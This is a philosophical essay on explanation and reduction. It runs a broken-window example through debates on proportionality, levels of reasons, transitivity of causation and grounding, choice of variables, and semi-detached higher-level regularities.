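The exact sequence meets the first requirement because it is sufficient for the reach. It fails the second because, without it, the monkey would most likely have had the same intention, realized by a slightly different sequence, and still have reached for the fruit. The intention meets both requirements. So a property can be sufficient for an effect without causing it, even when another property that depends on the first does cause it.

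They then restate the exclusion principle in terms of difference-makers: a higher-level property and the lower-level property that realizes it never both cause the same effect. Whether this is true varies from case to case. Let M be the higher-level property, N its actual lower-level realizer and B the effect. If M makes a difference to B, whether the principle holds depends on what happens in the most similar situations in which N is missing but M is still present.

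| In those situations | Result |
|---|---|
| B still occurs in at least some of them | M causes B, and N does not |
| B occurs in none of them | M and N both cause B |

List and Menzies call the causal relation in the upper row *realization-insensitive*, because M would still have led to B if its realizer had been slightly different. This is the condition under which a higher-level cause excludes a lower-level one. A lower-level cause can also exclude a higher-level one, as Kim expected. If a pigeon pecks only at crimson, then a target's being crimson causes the peck and its being red does not, because the pigeon would not peck at other shades of red.

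The window seems at first to fit the upper row. Suppose the blow, treated again as a steady pull, puts the glass under 50 megapascals of stress. Let M be the fact that this pane fails below 50 megapascals, and N the exact position of every crack and bond. If one crack had been slightly further to the left, the pane would still have been too weak and would have broken anyway. So the pane's weakness, rather than the exact arrangement of its cracks and bonds, caused it to break.

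But N is extremely detailed, and a reductionist can choose a more general fact about small parts. By Griffith's relation, with the constant he measured, a pane fails at 50 megapascals if it has a crack about 0.05 millimetres long lying across the pull. One such general fact is therefore that the pane had a crack longer than 0.05 millimetres. Without any such crack, the pane would not have been so weak and would not have broken, so this fact makes a difference too. No nearby situation has the weakness without such a crack, so by List and Menzies's own result the weakness and the crack are both causes. Their argument counts against needless precision, but it gives no reason to prefer facts about wholes to suitably general facts about parts.

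Kim also replies that by "cause" he means whatever *produces* an effect, which is a stronger relation than dependence. List and Menzies answer that he never explains what production is. If it only means being reliably sufficient, then a man's taking a contraceptive pill produces his not getting pregnant, although the pill has nothing to do with it. They are right to ask for an account. Still, a piece of rock pressing on a bond is a fairly clear case of production, and a pane's failing below 50 megapascals is not. Kim's side has the advantage if explaining an event means saying what produced it, but List and Menzies have it if explaining means saying what the event depended on, as Woodward and Strevens hold in their different ways.

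### Bickle and the molecules of memory

John Bickle bases his "ruthless" reductionism on laboratory practice instead of premises about causation. *The first two decades of CREB-memory research* (Bickle, 2021) describes work on CREB, a protein that binds to DNA and affects which genes a cell uses. Researchers already knew that drugs that stop an animal from making new proteins prevent long-term memories from forming without affecting the initial learning. But these drugs block all protein synthesis at once, so researchers could not use them to identify which genes or molecules were responsible.

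A German laboratory had bred mice without two forms of CREB to study the liver. Alcino Silva's group in New York compared the memory of these mice with that of normal littermates. The mutants did as well as their littermates on various tasks shortly after training, but worse on long-term versions of them. In slices of the mutants' hippocampus, the connections between cells strengthened normally at first, but the later phase of strengthening was deficient.

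Later experiments manipulated CREB in particular cells. Sheena Josselyn, working with Silva, used a virus to raise CREB activity in about 15% of the neurons in a region of the amygdala and then taught mice to fear a tone. The treated neurons were three to four times as likely as untreated ones to have been active when the mice later recalled the tone. When the virus carried a defective version of CREB, the treated neurons were one-twelfth as likely. In a follow-up, Josselyn's group killed the CREB-rich neurons after training. The mice lost the fear, apparently for good, whereas killing a similar number of neurons at random had no effect.

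In *Structuralist Contributions*, Bickle calls this pattern "intervene and track". Experimenters change a molecule and follow the effects up to behaviour. He thinks such an experiment is itself a reduction, and that no one has to derive psychology from chemistry. Once it succeeds, the molecules explain the behaviour directly. In his view, descriptions of memory systems and brain regions keep only a heuristic role. They help scientists decide which behaviour to test and where to look for the molecules, but the molecular account replaces them as the explanation.

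The CREB experiments are strong evidence that lower-level facts explain memory, but much weaker evidence that nothing else does. Changing the protein changed long-term memory and left short-term memory alone, which is what anyone who equates explainers with difference-makers would ask for. But another of Bickle's examples shows that other facts matter too. Ted Abel and colleagues bred mice with an extra gene that interferes with the activation of CREB, mostly in the forebrain. The mice learned to fear both a place and a cue, but their long-term memory of the place was poor while their memory of the cue was normal. Remembering the place depends on the hippocampus and remembering the cue on the amygdala, where, Abel's group suggested, the extra gene was perhaps less active. To explain why only one memory was impaired, one has to say which region the molecule was in and what that region does,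 as well as what the molecule does.

Bickle could answer that a region's contribution is itself molecular and that further experiments will replace talk of regions too. They may, but the experiments so far haven't done so. Killing the CREB-rich neurons suggests the opposite, since it destroyed whole cells and showed that the memory depended on them.

Mechanists object more generally that a mechanism, unlike a mere aggregate, has causal powers that its components lack individually. Couch relies on this contrast in *Clarifying the relation between mechanistic explanations and reductionism*. A nerve cell, for example, consists only of its components, but it sends a signal along its length, which no ion in it does.

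Kim would agree, since he said the same about his vase. The objection works against anyone who expects a single molecule, taken out of its setting, to explain a memory, but not against a reductionist who cites *all* the molecules and their arrangement, because the molecules arranged that way are the cell.

Reductionist experiments can also be useful when reductionist explanation fails. Mace and colleagues note that even if the brain stores memories only in large groups of cells, research on smaller components can correct and sharpen theories about the groups. Bickle's own position has changed somewhat. In *New research tools suggest a "levels-less" image of the behaving organism* (2022), he and his colleagues credit ruthless reductionism with guiding the first two decades of this research, but hope to dissolve the dispute by giving up the picture of levels.

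### Multiple realization and the interest in generality

Many philosophers think reductionism is refuted by *multiple realization*, the possibility that many different lower-level arrangements can produce the same higher-level property. A standard example is Putnam's square peg, which won't fit through a round hole. In *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, Sober (1999) replies that a particle-level account still explains why the peg doesn't fit, even if it explains too much.

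He compares the particles with the peg's colour. The peg would still have got stuck if it had been a different colour, or if its particles had been different but its shape and rigidity the same. Yet the colour has no causal role, whereas the particles hold the peg in shape. One also cannot show that the shape matters more by varying it while keeping the particles exactly as they are, because no such peg is possible.

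Sober's best example is smoking. Suppose that cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, A₁ or A₂, and that they give lung cancer to a proportion p₁ or p₂ of the smokers who inhale them. The risk from smoking in general is then a weighted average:

p = p₁ × Pr(A₁ | smoking) + p₂ × Pr(A₂ | smoking)

Suppose 70% of smokers inhale A₁, which carries a 20% risk of cancer, and the rest inhale A₂, which carries a 5% risk. The overall risk for smokers is then 15.5%. If a woman who inhaled A₁ gets cancer, "she smoked" explains it, but "she inhaled A₁" gives her risk more accurately and may also indicate which kind of tumour she has and how to treat it. It would be strange to call "she inhaled A₁" a terrible explanation just because other smokers inhale something else.

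The philosopher Jerry Fodor used multiple realization to argue that lower-level laws cannot explain higher-level ones. If each realizer of P leads to some realizer of Q, then P leads to Q, but deriving this requires a long "either A₁ or A₂ or ..." statement, which Fodor denied could be a law. Sober sees no reason why it couldn't be one. The law that water boils above 100°C at a certain pressure also covers many cases (101°C, 102°C and so on), and seems simpler only because there is a short phrase for them.

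Sober thinks the account of the peg in terms of shape is more general, because it covers wooden and steel pegs alike, while the particle account is deeper. Science pursues both generality and depth, and he thinks choosing between them is a matter of taste or interest, so he does not conclude that lower-level explanations are always better. He also rejects the idea that we should discard psychology or biology if physics could explain the same events. Evidence can support both "smoking causes cancer" and "A₁ causes cancer", since the two claims are not rivals.

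"Taste" fits some of these cases better than others. The chemistry of smoke improves the explanation because the two carcinogens carry different risks. If p₁ and p₂ were equal, we would learn nothing more about whether a smoker would get cancer by finding out which one she had inhaled. The same is true of the peg's particles, which are conditionally irrelevant in Woodward's sense. People may still find facts about the particles interesting, but whether the outcome depends on those facts is not a matter of taste. "They explain better" is therefore true of some effects and false of others, and Sober's example supports it only where different realizers have different effects.

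The mildest claim has more general support. Sober calls physics *causally complete* if the physical facts at one time fix the probabilities of everything later, so that adding the higher-level facts at that time changes nothing:

Pr(later event | physical facts and higher-level facts) = Pr(later event | physical facts)

He proves that this holds if the physical facts at a time determine the higher-level facts at the same time, which most defenders of multiple realization accept. The reverse usually fails. Once we know that someone smokes, for example, learning that the smoke contains A₁ can still change the probability of cancer. If citing an event's causes explains it, physics can in principle explain every event that a higher-level science can. But the equation implies only that the higher-level facts add nothing for someone who already has *all* the physical facts, so a short account of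 the window that mentions a rock and a weak pane may also be an explanation.

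## Does what explains an explainer also explain the phenomenon?

The throw explains why the window broke, and the cracks in the glass explain why the throw broke it. Whether the cracks also explain why the window broke depends on two questions that are easy to confuse. Can a complete answer to "Why did the window break?" include facts that only explain why the throw broke it? And if A explains B and B explains C, does A always explain C? Someone can consistently answer yes to one question and no to the other.

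### Second-level explainers in the answer

Lawler accepts, for the sake of argument, Skow's claims that only causes and grounds are first-level reasons and that laws are never more than second-level reasons. But she points out that these claims don't settle what a correct answer to a why-question may mention. Skow needs the further premise that correct answers cite *only* first-level reasons.

Without that premise, Skow cannot accuse Hempel, Salmon and Woodward of confusing the levels. All three allow laws or other generalizations into the answer, but none has to say that a law is the same kind of reason as a cause. They may reject the premise, which Lawler thinks is more likely than so many philosophers making such an elementary mistake.

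Skow regards the premise as uncontroversial and does not argue for it directly, but Lawler finds two arguments for it in Skow's discussion of the dropped rock. One is that the law answers the follow-up question of why a drop from that height leads to that speed. She replies that something can answer a related question and still be part of the answer to the original one. Suppose someone asks where you parked, and you say next to Juliana's house, the only building in the street with a blue roof. The detail about the roof helps them recognize the house, but it is still part of your answer about the car.

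The other argument is that the law alone doesn't answer why the rock landed at 4.4 metres per second. Lawler replies that part of an answer need not itself be an answer. Someone who has rescued a swimmer might explain how by saying, "I jumped into the water, swam 5 metres, grabbed her, and brought her ashore." Swimming 5 metres doesn't rescue anyone by itself, but it is part of the answer.

These replies show only that second-level reasons *could* be parts of answers. Lawler gives two further arguments that some of them are, the first of which is about completeness. A complete answer to "Who robbed the bank?" names everyone who robbed it, and she suggests that a complete answer to a why-question likewise gives everything the event depends on. The rock's speed depends on the law as well as on the height of the drop, and Jane's failure to share out her 23 strawberries depends on the fact that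 3 does not divide 23. If completeness instead depends on who is asking, the answer has to include the arithmetic for anyone who doesn't know it.

Her other argument uses Skow's party example against him. The law about falling bodies completes an answer that cites the drop, because it connects the drop to the speed, whereas "He's sick" does not complete the answer "no". It is also natural to say that the rock landed at that speed *because* it fell 1 metre and speed depends on height in this way.

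*Preliminaries* (2023), the opening chapter of a book on explanation, defends Skow against the argument from completeness. Someone who asks who made a sound and hears a name will be satisfied only if they realize that the name belongs to an agent, yet "that is an agent" is not part of the answer. So an answer can leave out something a listener must know to find it satisfying. The chapter also questions what kind of dependence Lawler has in mind, since if the speed depended on the law causally or metaphysically, the law would seem to be a first-level reason, which Lawler has agreed it is not.

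Lawler could make the weaker claim that the rock would probably have landed at a different speed if speed had depended on height in some other way. This can be true even if laws don't cause anything. But then her two arguments conflict in the case of Jill and Joan. The window would have stayed intact if Jill had never thrown her rock, so its survival doesn't depend on her throw, and a complete list of what it depends on would omit the throw. Yet the throw does complete the answer that cites Joan's catch. "The window stayed intact because Jill threw a rock at it and Joan caught it" sounds fine. Lawler claims only that *some* answers include second-level reasons, so the case does not refute her. It does suggest that being a second-level reason is not what makes a fact part of an answer. The crack in the broken window is a better candidate for inclusion than Jill's throw, since that window would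 have survived the rock without the crack.

Laws have a weaker claim than cracks to be among the reasons why a window broke. Väyrynen takes the argument for this from Jonathan Dancy's work on duties. People can have a duty only to do what they are able to do. If the ability were one of the *reasons* for the duty, anyone told that a person had a duty would already know one of the reasons for it, whatever the duty was. In the same way, if the laws of mechanics were among the reasons why the window broke, we would know one of those reasons before looking at the window, whereas we have to look to find the crack.

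Skow's defenders can also explain why an answer without the law seems to lack something. *Preliminaries* distinguishes *telling* people why something happens from *explaining* it to them. A bad teacher might give students a list of sentences to memorize. One correctly attributes the planets' motions to their masses and positions, and another states a law of gravitation that the students can't follow. The teacher has told them why the planets move this way but hasn't explained it to them. People who ask why usually want an explanation, so they expect to hear how the cause and effect are connected, even if that isn't strictly part of the answer.

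This leaves little of the dispute with Lawler. Both sides can agree that the drop caused the speed, that the law did not, and that someone who has no idea how the drop and the speed are connected doesn't understand what happened. They still disagree about how much of this the word "answer" covers.

A separate question is whether the law is *itself* a reason why the rock landed at that speed, as Pincock's Woodward seems to hold. *Preliminaries* uses the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer's terms, calling causes and grounds the *sources* of an explanation and laws its *links*. The chapter argues that if a link were also a reason, a further link would have to connect it to the event, that link would be a reason too, and so on without end. This is a good argument against treating the law as an extra reason alongside the drop. It is less effective against Pincock's Woodward, who treats the cause and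 the regularity together as a single reason and may not think that this reason needs another regularity to connect it to the effect.

### Causal chains

Suppose someone in a bad temper throws a rock at a cracked window and breaks it. The temper explains why the throw happened, and the crack explains why the throw broke the window. In a causal chain, each event explains why the next one happened, as the temper explains the throw. It is natural to think that each event also explains all the later ones, so that the temper explains the breakage too. The philosopher David Lewis built this idea into his definition of causation, which says that one event causes another if a chain of events connects them, each of which would not have happened without the one before.

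Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, discusses two counterexamples from other philosophers:

- A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks. It passes just over his head, and he survives. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved his life, but the boulder did not cause him to survive.
- A right-handed terrorist is about to set off a bomb when a dog bites his right hand. He presses the button with his left hand, and the bomb goes off. The bite made him use his left hand, and pressing the button with that hand caused the explosion, but the bite did not.

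Lewis wanted chains to deal with backups, like the grandmother with the second cannonball. In Hitchcock's version, a trainee assassin shoots someone while a supervisor stands by, ready to fire if the trainee loses his nerve. Lewis connects the shot to the death through the bullet in mid-air. Without the shot, the bullet would not have been there. If the bullet had then vanished, the victim would have lived, because the supervisor had held back once the trainee fired.

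Hitchcock thinks this gets people's judgements the wrong way round. They would have to notice causation where it takes a trained philosopher to find the chain, and miss it in the boulder case, where the chain is obvious. He proposes looking for an *active route* instead. To find one, we hold fixed something that happened off the route and ask whether the effect still depends on the cause. If we hold fixed that the supervisor did not fire, the victim would have lived had the trainee not fired, so there is an active route from the shot to the death. But the hiker would have survived without the boulder whether or not he ducked, so there is no active route from the boulder to his survival.

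Hitchcock can also explain why causation *seems* to pass along every chain. In most chains, the last event depends on the first as well as on the one just before it. In the case of the broken window, the throw put the glass under stress, the stress broke the bonds at the tip of a crack, and the crack ran across the pane. Without the throw, the window would not have broken. Jill's throw is instead like the boulder, because it led to the catch that kept the window intact.

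Skow has more trouble with chains that run through a standing condition. Suppose a scratch last winter started the crack, and the pane would otherwise have survived the rock. The breakage depends on the scratch, so Lewis counts the scratch as one of its causes, and Skow counts every cause as a first-level reason. But in Skow's 2018 theory, the crack is a state and only a second-level reason. The scratch would then help to explain the breakage through something that doesn't itself explain it. Skow could reply that the scratch didn't cause the breakage and only put the glass in a condition in which a rock could break it. He wouldn't need this reply on his 2016 theory, which counts the crack as a reason at both levels.

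### Chains of grounds

Schaffer thinks of grounding as a counterpart of causation, so he expected to find exceptions to transitivity there too. *Is Grounding Transitive and Irreflexive?* (2013), a seminar handout, sets out his examples. One concerns a ball that is spherical except for a small dent. If S is its exact shape, three claims all seem true:

1. The ball has shape S partly in virtue of having a dent.
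2. The ball is more or less spherical in virtue of having shape S.
3. The ball is *not* more or less spherical even partly in virtue of having a dent.

If partial grounding always passed along chains, the first two claims would rule out the third.

The broken window is a similar case. Suppose one corner of the pane stayed in the frame. This is part of the exact pattern in which the pane broke, and breaking in that pattern is one way of breaking. But nobody would say the window broke partly because a corner stayed in place.

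Krämer and Roski (2017), in *Difference-making grounds*, offer a reply that keeps grounding transitive. Their example is a ball that is red except for a green spot covering less than 1% of its surface. They call a ball "largely red" if at least 99% of it is red. The green spot is part of the ball's exact colouring, and that colouring makes the ball largely red. They are inclined to accept that the spot therefore partly grounds the ball's being largely red, but they deny that it explains this, because the spot makes no difference to whether the ball is largely red.

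By their definition, a fact makes a difference if some collection of facts is enough to ground the outcome but is no longer enough without that fact. The green spot fails this test because painting it doesn't change how much red paint is needed to make the ball largely red. A patch of red passes because some collection of red patches covers exactly 99% of the ball and would fall short without that one. In the case of the broken window, the surviving corner is like the green spot, and the bonds that parted are like the red patches. Enough of those bonds together make up a break, and each one belongs to some collection that is only just enough.

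The spot is even worse than a fact that makes no difference, because if the ball had *not* been largely red, the spot would have been part of the reason it wasn't. Krämer and Roski call such a fact a "subversive double agent", and they doubt that mentioning one could resolve anyone's puzzlement. They distinguish telling someone why from explaining why, as *Preliminaries* does, so they can say that "the ball is largely red partly because of the green spot" is true but hopeless as an explanation.

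Schaffer keeps a form of transitivity by adding contrasts. The ball's having a dent *rather than none* grounds its having shape S *rather than a perfect sphere's shape*. Its having shape S *rather than, say, a pancake's shape* grounds its being roughly spherical. The contrasts for shape S differ, so the two steps don't form a chain. Krämer and Roski show that the problem returns with a different choice of contrast. Their example contrasts a largely red ball that has a green spot with a ball that is red at the spot but green over half its surface. The spot's being green rather than red is part of the difference between these colourings, so it partly grounds the ball's having the first colouring rather than the second. That in turn grounds the ball's being largely red rather than half green. The contrasts now match, so transitivity implies that the ball is largely red rather than half green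 partly because the spot is green.

If Krämer and Roski are right, Skow has a problem with grounds that he doesn't have with laws. He says that every ground of an event is a reason why it happened, so if grounding is transitive, the corner that stayed in the frame is a reason why the window broke. He could accept this and add that it would be a very bad response to anyone who asked. His distinction between answers and good responses would then have to allow for true answers that are bad responses, as well as good responses that contain more than the answer.

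Krämer and Roski also apply proportionality to grounds. A street sign's exact shade of red makes it red, which makes it signal-coloured (red, yellow or green). They call the exact shade a *weak* difference-maker, since a slightly different shade would also have made the sign signal-coloured, and redness a *strong* one. They suggest that weak difference-makers often explain poorly. The exact arrangement of cracks in the pane is likewise a weak difference-maker for its brittleness, while the presence of some crack longer than a certain length is a strong one. The cracks may therefore explain the brittleness of the glass even if not every detail about them does.

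### Deduction from the particles

Deductions can be chained. If we can deduce the shape and rigidity of Putnam's peg from its particles, and deduce from its shape and rigidity that it gets stuck, then we can deduce from its particles that it gets stuck. Putnam denies that this deduction explains why the peg gets stuck, because it buries the relevant facts.

Lugg objects that Putnam has made being revealing part of the meaning of "explanation". Someone else could hold that whatever allows us to deduce a fact explains it, however inconvenient the deduction. Then what explains an explainer would also explain the phenomenon, though the explanation might not be revealing. Lugg gives more weight to the point that reducing one science to another requires derivations, not explanations, so a reductionist could accept Putnam's point and still pursue the reduction. That may help someone who wants to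 derive psychology from physics, but not someone who claims that the particles explain why the peg gets stuck.

We can deduce a flagpole's height from its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height, so deduction alone isn't enough for explanation. The deduction about the peg, unlike the one about the flagpole, follows real grounds and causes, because the particles and the forces between them make the peg rigid. The peg case also differs from Schaffer's, in which the dent contributes nothing to the ball's roundness. These differences support Sober's view that the particle account explains too much rather than nothing.

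Putnam might not have minded this conclusion, since Sober reports that Putnam did not care whether people called the particle account a "terrible" explanation or no explanation at all. To that extent, the dispute over whether the particle account explains the peg's behavior is about the word "explanation".

But Putnam also held that more general explanations are *objectively* better, since science looks for laws and general explanations bring out the relevant ones. Sober replies that there are laws about particles too, so an interest in laws is no reason to prefer the more general explanation. He also points out that, in a footnote, Putnam says identifying mental states with physical ones would explain nothing in psychology even if minds could exist only in the usual biological material. Greater generality cannot be the reason for this claim, because the mental and physical descriptions would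 then apply to the same creatures.

Putnam also argued against reduction on the grounds that the laws of economics or biology don't follow from physics without extra assumptions that are accidental from the point of view of physics. Lugg replies that this is just as true inside physics. Kepler's laws follow approximately from Newton's only if the central body is far heavier than the others and all of them are far apart. Even the peg's behaviour doesn't follow from the laws of particle physics without facts about how its particles are arranged. Griffith's relation likewise implies nothing about a particular window without the length of a crack. So a lower-level explanation of the breakage always needs facts about this pane as well as laws about glass.

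### The window on each view

The table applies each view to facts about the small parts of the window. "Difference-making" covers Woodward, Strevens, and List and Menzies, who do not always agree. Few of these philosophers have discussed windows in such detail, so most entries follow from what they say about other cases.

| Lower-level fact | Link to the breakage | Skow | Mechanists | Difference-making | Reductionists |
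|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first bonds at the tip of a crack parted | cause | first-level | first-level | first-level, but not which bonds they were | first-level |
| Bonds parted right across the pane | ground | first-level | first-level | first-level | first-level |
| The pane already had a long enough crack | standing condition, and a ground of brittleness | both levels (2016); second-level only (2018) | first-level for the *capacity* to break; unsettled for the breakage | first-level | first-level |
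| Every crack and bond had its exact position | the same, in needless detail | second-level at most | irrelevant, unless the question calls for it | irrelevant | first-level |
| Griffith's relation and the laws for bonds hold | law | second-level only | unsettled | first-level for Pincock's Woodward; unsettled for Strevens | unsettled |
| One corner stayed in the frame | idle part of how the pane broke | first-level if grounding is transitive; otherwise irrelevant | irrelevant | irrelevant | irrelevant |

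All four views count the breaking of the bonds as a first-level explainer, so they can all accept that what small parts *do* can explain what happens to a large object. They disagree about the condition the parts were already in, how precisely to describe it, and the laws.

Some of the disagreement about the crack is verbal. If Lawler wants to include the crack in the answer and Skow wants to mention it only in a good response, they can still agree about the glass. But whether a state such as being cracked can be a cause is a substantive question, and so is whether a scratch can be a cause of the breakage when the crack it left is not, because different views on these questions lead to different views about what caused the glass to break.

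Philosophers disagree about whether the dispute over laws is verbal. *Preliminaries* quotes Lange's view that it is a matter of context and convenience whether we treat the indivisibility of 23 by 3 as a reason for Jane's failure or as a reason why other facts are reasons for it. After all, one can always turn a rule of inference into an extra premise. Pincock thinks the dispute is substantial, and the chapter gives a reason to agree. If laws are only links, a chain of reasons can end without leaving any reason unexplained, whereas if laws are themselves reasons, each law in the chain needs explaining too.

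The disagreement over whether the exact positions of the cracks and bonds are "irrelevant" or "first-level" is smaller than it sounds. As with the peg, much of the dispute is about whether an explanation with too much detail still counts as an explanation. But it is a substantive question whether the shorter, more general explanation is better in itself or only better for people who want to know about windows in general.

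## Is the choice of explanatory vocabulary fixed by the world or by the inquirer?

Anyone who explains the broken window has to choose an *explanatory vocabulary*, a set of entities and variables in which to state the explanation. One vocabulary contains rocks and brittle panes, another cracks and bonds, and a third only particles. Proportionality, the requirement that a cause include as much detail as the effect depends on and no more, may not settle which vocabulary to use. It compares causes that someone has already described, and the result may depend on how they described them.

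### The variables problem

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality cannot favour higher-level explanations until someone has chosen which variables to compare. She criticises Woodward's theory, which treats causes and effects as *variables*. Woodward requires only that a variable can take at least two values, as the colour of a card or the speed of a rock can. To explain an event, one says which value the cause had and how the effect would have differed if that value had been different.

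"The pigeon pecked because the card was scarlet" is incomplete until someone says what colour the card might have been instead. Suppose the laboratory has only two cards, one scarlet and one cyan (a greenish blue), and the pigeon pecks only at the scarlet one. Woodward's 2010 definition of proportionality requires, roughly, that each value of the cause goes with a different value of the effect. The variable "scarlet or cyan" meets this requirement, and so does "red or not red". With these two cards, both variables give the right prediction every time.

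Now the laboratory buys a crimson card, and the pigeon pecks at that too. This is a problem for describing the cause as "scarlet or not scarlet", because crimson isn't scarlet. The description "scarlet or cyan" still passes, because crimson is not one of its values. The comparison between descriptions has changed because the list of colours has changed, even though the pigeon's training and its peck at the scarlet card are the same as before.

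| Values of the cause variable | One value for pecking, one for not pecking? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| scarlet / not scarlet | no, since "not scarlet" includes crimson | all colours |
| scarlet / cyan | yes | two colours |
| red / not red | yes | all colours |
| every shade listed separately | no, since many shades lead to a peck | all colours |
| red card, food, a tickle or a current in the brain / none of these | yes | all colours and several other causes |

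Franklin-Hall points out that the same method works for any event. One value is the exact state of things beforehand, and the other is any exact state that would have prevented the event. For the window, "the momentum was 5 rather than 1" passes just as well as "the momentum was above 2 rather than at most 2".

An obvious repair is to require that the values cover every way the effect or its absence could come about, which she calls *exhaustivity*. This rules out "scarlet or cyan", but it is too strong, because it ranks the long either-or variable in the last row above plain "red". No ecologist explains a shortage of rabbits by saying there was a boom in foxes, or a flood, or an outbreak of rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that buried the warrens.

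She then considers adding *stability*, which measures how few background conditions a causal relation needs. The red card causes pecking only in good light, whereas food may need moving air to carry its smell. The either-or variable needs all these conditions together, so its relation to pecking is less stable than that of "red". This seems to favour the ordinary explanation, but we can also write the conditions into the variable itself, as in "a red card in good light with the optic nerve intact, or food in moving air, or ...". The resulting variable has two values, covers every possibility and needs no background conditions, because it already contains them. It passes every test, yet anyone who cites it says little more than that circumstances were such that the pigeon would peck. Franklin-Hall compares it to Molière's joke that opium puts people to sleep because of its sleep-inducing power.

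She concludes that Woodward needs some restriction on the variables themselves. As with the parts of mechanisms, she does not think it is enough to require whatever scientists actually use. She is also wary of requiring "natural" properties if philosophers identify them simply by looking at the science.

### What makes one variable better than another

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, accepts that "scarlet or cyan" defeats his earlier definition. His new version fixes the effect, then compares true explanations of it and ranks highest the one that most fully represents what the effect depends on. "Scarlet or cyan" gives no information about crimson or green cards, so "red or not red" is better. He also drops the requirement that each value of the cause have a different effect. As Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober had pointed out, it would be absurd to deny that X's being 3 caused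 Y to be 6 just because Y is also 6 when X is 22.

Woodward's answer to the either-or variable depends on the difference between a variable and its values. A cannonball cannot have a mass of both 10 and 20 kilograms at once, so these are two values of one variable. But someone can show the pigeon a red card with or without tickling it, so colour and tickling are two variables. The difference matters because the two causes work by different routes. A blindfold blocks the effect of the red card but not of the tickle. A model with separate variables can represent this by deleting one of its two links, but a model that combines the causes can't, because it has only one link.

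This is a good reply to the lumped variable, but some strange variables also combine freely. Suppose a variable M has one value when the card and the tickling "match", meaning that the card is red and someone tickles the pigeon or that neither is true, and another value when they don't. Any colour can go with either value of M, and colour and M together determine whether anyone tickles the pigeon. If we change the card's colour while keeping M fixed, we also have to start or stop the tickling, so even a blindfolded pigeon will seem to respond to colour. Colour and tickling are better variables than colour and M because an experimenter can block the effect of one and leave the effect of the other intact, which is possible because of how pigeons work, whatever anyone's interests are.

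Woodward has also proposed seven criteria for good variables, which Rice (2024) reproduces in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*. One is that changing the variable should have an unambiguous effect. Total cholesterol is a standard example of a variable that fails. A rise of 20 units can come from low-density cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, or from high-density cholesterol, which doesn't, so it has no single effect on the heart. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* attributes the ambiguity to the variable itself, since it would remain even in a study free of confounding and random error. A blog post, *But where do the variables of my causal model come from*, generalizes the condition by counting a high-level variable as good if its effect is the same however the lower level realizes it. The rock's momentum meets this condition when the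 effect in question is whether the pane breaks.

These criteria can exclude a bad higher-level variable, but they do not show that a good one is better than a detailed account. A list of every shade, with a rule for which shades lead to a peck, describes the pigeon's behaviour as fully as "red" does. Woodward agrees, saying that his condition *permits* but does not require the coarser description. He claims only that the higher-level explanation is no worse when the extra detail makes no further difference to the effect.

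Woodward also limits the comparison to explanations that somebody can produce. In the mid-1950s the physicist Richard Feynman said that he did not understand why superconductivity occurs, although he had helped create the theory of electrons from which it presumably follows. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained it by working out what it depends on. The example is a good reason not to count "it follows from physics" as an explanation. But Franklin-Hall was asking whether the higher-level explanation would still be better if we also had the lower-level one, and Woodward doesn't try to show that it would. He doubts that anyone has trustworthy intuitions about, say, an explanation of the stock market in terms of particles.

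### Why there are higher-level regularities

The success of some higher-level vocabularies is the best evidence that the choice of vocabulary isn't just a matter of convenience. In Robertson and Wilson's volume, Strevens asks why so much high-level behaviour is semi-detached, meaning that other high-level facts are enough to predict and explain it.

A summary of a system's starting state is not always enough to predict what the system will do. In John Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die by simple rules. The glider and the R-pentomino are both figures that start with five live cells. The glider moves across the grid forever unless it meets something. The R-pentomino takes 1,103 steps to settle down, and by then it consists of 116 cells and has sent off six gliders. Someone who knew only the number of live cells at the start could not have predicted either outcome.

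Real populations are much better behaved. A simple model of rabbits and foxes, due to Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, has just two equations:

dx/dt = Rx − Pxy

dy/dt = Qxy − Sy

Here x is the number of rabbits and y the number of foxes. Rabbits breed at rate R, and foxes eat them at a rate that depends on how often the two meet. Foxes breed in proportion to what they eat and die at rate S. Both numbers stay constant when x = S/Q and y = R/P. If, per year, R is 0.5, P is 0.01, Q is 0.001 and S is 0.2, the populations balance at 200 rabbits and 50 foxes. If a poison then kills both species at an extra rate of 0.1 a year, R falls to 0.4 and S rises to 0.3. The balance moves to 300 rabbits and 40 foxes, so the number of rabbits rises even though the poison kills them. According to Strevens, such elementary models rarely predict exact numbers well, but they predict and explain effects of this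 kind.

The equations leave out the position of each fox and rabbit, although whether a rabbit survives the afternoon depends on it. According to Strevens, such details mostly cancel out, so they affect which foxes die but have little effect on how many. He compares the death of a fox to drawing a black ball from an urn. If each of 50 foxes has a 20% chance of dying this year, we should expect about 10 deaths, typically give or take 3. With 5,000 foxes, we should expect 1,000 deaths, give or take 28. The uncertainty falls from more than a quarter of the expected total to less than 3%.

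The explanation requires that each animal's chance of dying depends only on high-level facts and that the deaths are nearly independent. Old and sick foxes die more often than others, but a model can allow for this by counting age groups separately, and the size of an age group is still a high-level fact. The animals also affect each other all the time. Strevens replies that things can interact and still be statistically independent. If two tossed coins collide in mid-air, the collision may change how both land, but in many conditions knowing how one landed doesn't help predict the other. Tiny differences in where an animal goes make its fate hard to predict and also help spread the risks evenly.

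Strevens argues that ecologists and physicists apply their statistical models very widely, in reply to a sceptic who might say that scientists only look for regularities where they are easy to find. When a model fails, they usually add more high-level information instead of tracking individuals, and this often works.

He insists that objective properties of a system, not anyone's aims or beliefs, determine whether its behaviour is semi-detached. This seems right, except that the modeller decides how closely a prediction has to match the facts. An ecologist may be content if a forecast of 300 rabbits is roughly correct, so a behaviour can be semi-detached by the ecologist's standards but not by those of someone who needs an exact count.

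Under an even pull, a pane of glass generally fails at its most dangerous crack, and the many harmless cracks do nothing to compensate for it, so cancelling out doesn't explain why panes break as they do. A single small detail can determine how strong a pane is, and we learn more about its strength from the length of that one crack than from the fact that glass is brittle. But the positions of most other cracks and bonds hardly matter. *Autonomy generalised* allows for such cases by treating a higher level's independence as partial, so that some lower-level details matter while others don't. The facts favour a vocabulary of populations for rabbits, and one that includes both panes and at least one crack for windows.

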